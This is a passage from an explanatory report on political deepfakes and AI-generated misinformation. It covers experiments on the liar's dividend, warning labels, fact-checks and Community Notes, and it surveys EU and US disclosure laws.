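| Video, November 2022 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

After the text reports in 2021, about 44% of participants who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Politicians also gained more support by lying than by apologising, but a fact-check could eliminate the gain.

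The denials worked without consistently reducing belief in the scandal, so part of the dividend must come from something else, such as giving supporters a reason to stand by their politician. The denials also didn't reduce trust in the media. The weak results for video are reassuring, but calling a video a deepfake is a less simple denial than calling a text report false, because it implies that somebody went to the trouble of making a fake.

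A newer experiment did find that falsely calling a real video a deepfake can help a politician. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German participants genuine footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the speaker was drunk. Some then read a statement that the video was a deepfake, and others read an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology.

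The experiment had no group that read no reply, so most of that gap probably reflects the harm done by apologising, since admitting to being drunk at work is bound to make a leader look worse. The researchers estimate that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points came from people taking the video for a deepfake. Slurred speech also looks like a flaw in a bad deepfake, so the lie may have been unusually plausible.

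Denials can fail. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)* describes how Ardol, a Sudanese politician, answered a damaging recording by writing that it was now easy to imitate anybody's voice. One user replied that nobody would bother to fake the voice of someone with so little influence. In that case, as with actual deepfakes, people often based their disbelief on the source's reputation or their own politics rather than on signs of AI.

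Party loyalty may lead people to reject real footage even if nobody tells them to. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats accepted a genuine leaked clip of Obama hinting at a deal with Russia's president after the election. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

### How serious the danger is

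People who think the danger is overstated can point to findings that fake video, audio and text deceive people at equal rates, that the damage to reputations fades within a week, and that the fakes did not change anyone's wider political views. Their best argument is that researchers pay participants to look at a fake, while outside the laboratory most people never see it or scroll past.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion by chatbots, not deepfakes, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, it quietly argued for eight weeks against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case, as in a typical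 survey experiment.

In the quiet version, 40% of participants never encountered an argument about basic income. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them was only about 0.06, so lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade much less than a full argument. A deepfake in a social media feed is often more like a passing remark. But a video can reach millions of people who never raised its subject, so deepfakes may lose less of their effect outside the laboratory than chatbots do.

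The opposite case is that a fake that deceives 42% of people, as many as a false news story does, is still dangerous, and AI has made such videos much cheaper to make. Fakes also damage reputations when viewers don't believe them, so helping people spot fakes won't remove the harm. The experiments with Warren, Pelosi and Buma used fakes from 2020 and 2021, and people are worse at spotting those from current generators. In some experiments, seeing the same deepfake repeatedly made people more likely to believe it, although for Pelosi repetition only increased the damage to her reputation. Even an effect that fades within a week can hurt a candidate if the deepfake appears on the last day of the campaign.

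In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation (2026)*, 54 experts rated video deepfakes the most threatening kind of AI-made content, with an average of 6.19 compared with 5.57 for text. For health misinformation, however, they rated text highest. These ratings are opinions, and direct comparisons of video and text in politics mostly don't support so large a gap.

The evidence therefore suggests that deepfakes are not uniquely able to fool voters. It does support the narrower concerns that a fake can hurt the person it depicts and that a well-timed one could matter in a close race. It is less certain how much the liar's dividend adds to the harm, because studies of video have produced conflicting results.

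### Telling viewers that a video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment tested the effect of warnings with 275 participants. Some watched the deepfake, and others watched a genuine recording of an actor playing Carter. The warning was either general (deepfakes exist) or specific (this video had been flagged as a deepfake). The table shows the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video.

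| Warning | Deepfake | Genuine recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a comparison group, slot-machine noise drowned out the confession, and 10.4% judged him guilty. This baseline makes it possible to calculate how much of the deepfake's influence the specific warning removed:

share removed = (86.5 − 47.1) / (86.5 − 10.4) = 52%

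The warning therefore removed about half of the influence. Each group had only 34 to 40 people, so the true share could be much higher or lower. When the same warning was falsely applied to the genuine recording, it removed about 30% of the influence. A platform that wrongly flags real footage can give a guilty politician the liar's dividend even if the politician never claims the footage is fake.

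The general warning did not make people better at recognising the deepfake, but it made them less willing to judge Carter guilty, even when the recording was genuine. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings for this reason. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, media literacy tips before the video had almost no effect. In Barari and colleagues' test, people with higher digital literacy were better at spotting fakes, but because this compares different people, it doesn't show that a short lesson would help.

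Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, confirmed the main result with two much larger samples of 1,250 people in Britain. Their deepfake showed a woman on a podcast accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who had never seen the video.

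In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even the unflattering introduction and the warning together removed only about half of the effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in the story, because if the politician wasn't driving, somebody else was, and people fill that gap with the only name they have heard. That would be a good reason for corrections to say what did happen, where that is known.

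Real labels are probably weaker than these, because participants had to look at the warning on its own for at least five seconds.

### What "AI-generated" does not tell people

Many readers will take a label that says only "AI-generated" as a sign that the claim is false. The label would be accurate on the AI picture of Maduro under escort, but it could lead people to think that the US was not holding him. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments with almost 5,000 people in which this label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

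Labelling some false items may also lead people to assume that somebody has checked the rest, which psychologists call the *implied truth effect*. This may not happen, since other studies find that labels make people more suspicious of everything. If it does, it would add most to the credibility of out-of-context images. On the mix of images that Chrysidis and colleagues found, a platform that labelled AI-generated images perfectly would leave about 84% of all images unlabelled, including genuine photographs with false captions.

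A better label covers both the media and the claim. The label on the Maduro picture could read, "AI-generated picture. The US is holding Maduro, but this is not a photograph of his arrest." The screenshot about DeepSeek needs a label at least as much, and its label could read, "Genuine screenshot. App stores in Italy and some other countries blocked the app, but there was no worldwide ban."

### Fact-checks, notes and removal

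Fact-checks after viewing made people even less likely to believe the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma, but did not repair either politician's reputation. In the experiment with 2,085 people, a journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes eliminated it. The results may differ because participants in that experiment did not know the politician, so they based their opinion entirely on the fake and could discard it once the fake was exposed. People who already know a politician may have trouble separating what a fake added to their opinion from what they thought before.

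Community Notes work on spread as well as belief. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked about 40,000 posts on X for which users had proposed notes. Once a note appeared, it cut further reposts by nearly half. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only a little over a tenth, because raters have to approve a note before it appears. The relation is

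total reduction = share of reposts still to come × reduction after the note appears

so the two figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposts had typically happened before the note appeared. For the Matryoshka bots' posts, whose views stopped rising after the first hour, nearly any note would come too late.

Removal stops new people from seeing a post, but it does nothing for those who have already seen it, and they may never learn why it disappeared. It is also hard to make permanent. Brazil's Dona Maria, for example, quickly returned on new accounts. Removal makes the most sense for posts that do harm each time somebody sees them, such as fake nudes, or that tell people to do something dangerous.

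### Choosing a response

A false item with few viewers and no real reposts is often best left alone, since a correction might reach more people than the item did. If many people are sharing it, the next consideration is what they could do because of it. A joke needs correcting only if replies show that people believe a false claim it implies.

A clip like the minister's confession, released the day before a vote, needs a quick response even if the evidence is incomplete. A newsroom can say what it has and has not confirmed. Calling the clip fake before the evidence supports it risks discrediting a genuine recording. If the facts later become clear, the newsroom should publish the full account, because a bare warning probably leaves about half of the clip's influence in place.

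The person in the clip should also say what is true. However, Schiff and colleagues' results suggest that guilty politicians gain support by calling true stories fake, so an innocent politician's denial sounds the same as a guilty one's. An independent record of where the person was at the time is stronger evidence than a denial.

### Disclosure laws

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated". Obvious satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the disclosure duty. It gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026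 to add machine-readable marks to the generators' output.

The duty does not cover a private person who posts a deepfake for fun or out of conviction, or a genuine photograph with a false caption. It also requires a kind of disclosure that removed only part of a fake's influence in the experiments.

The United States has no general federal ban on election deepfakes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers intimate images, as AlgoSoc notes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided against a new rule on AI in campaign adverts, although existing law forbids candidates to fraudulently impersonate their opponents. The Federal Communications Commission has separately restricted robocalls with AI voices, like the one in which a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the January 2024 primary.

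Many states have passed their own laws, and some of these have conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech, which covers many false statements about politics. California passed two in 2024, after Elon Musk shared a video that imitated Kamala Harris with a cloned voice and that its maker called a parody. One law banned certain deceptive election content and required labels on satire. The other required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the first for violating free speech and the second for conflicting with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Laws against fraud and defamation still apply to deepfakes, but a court case usually takes far longer than an election campaign.
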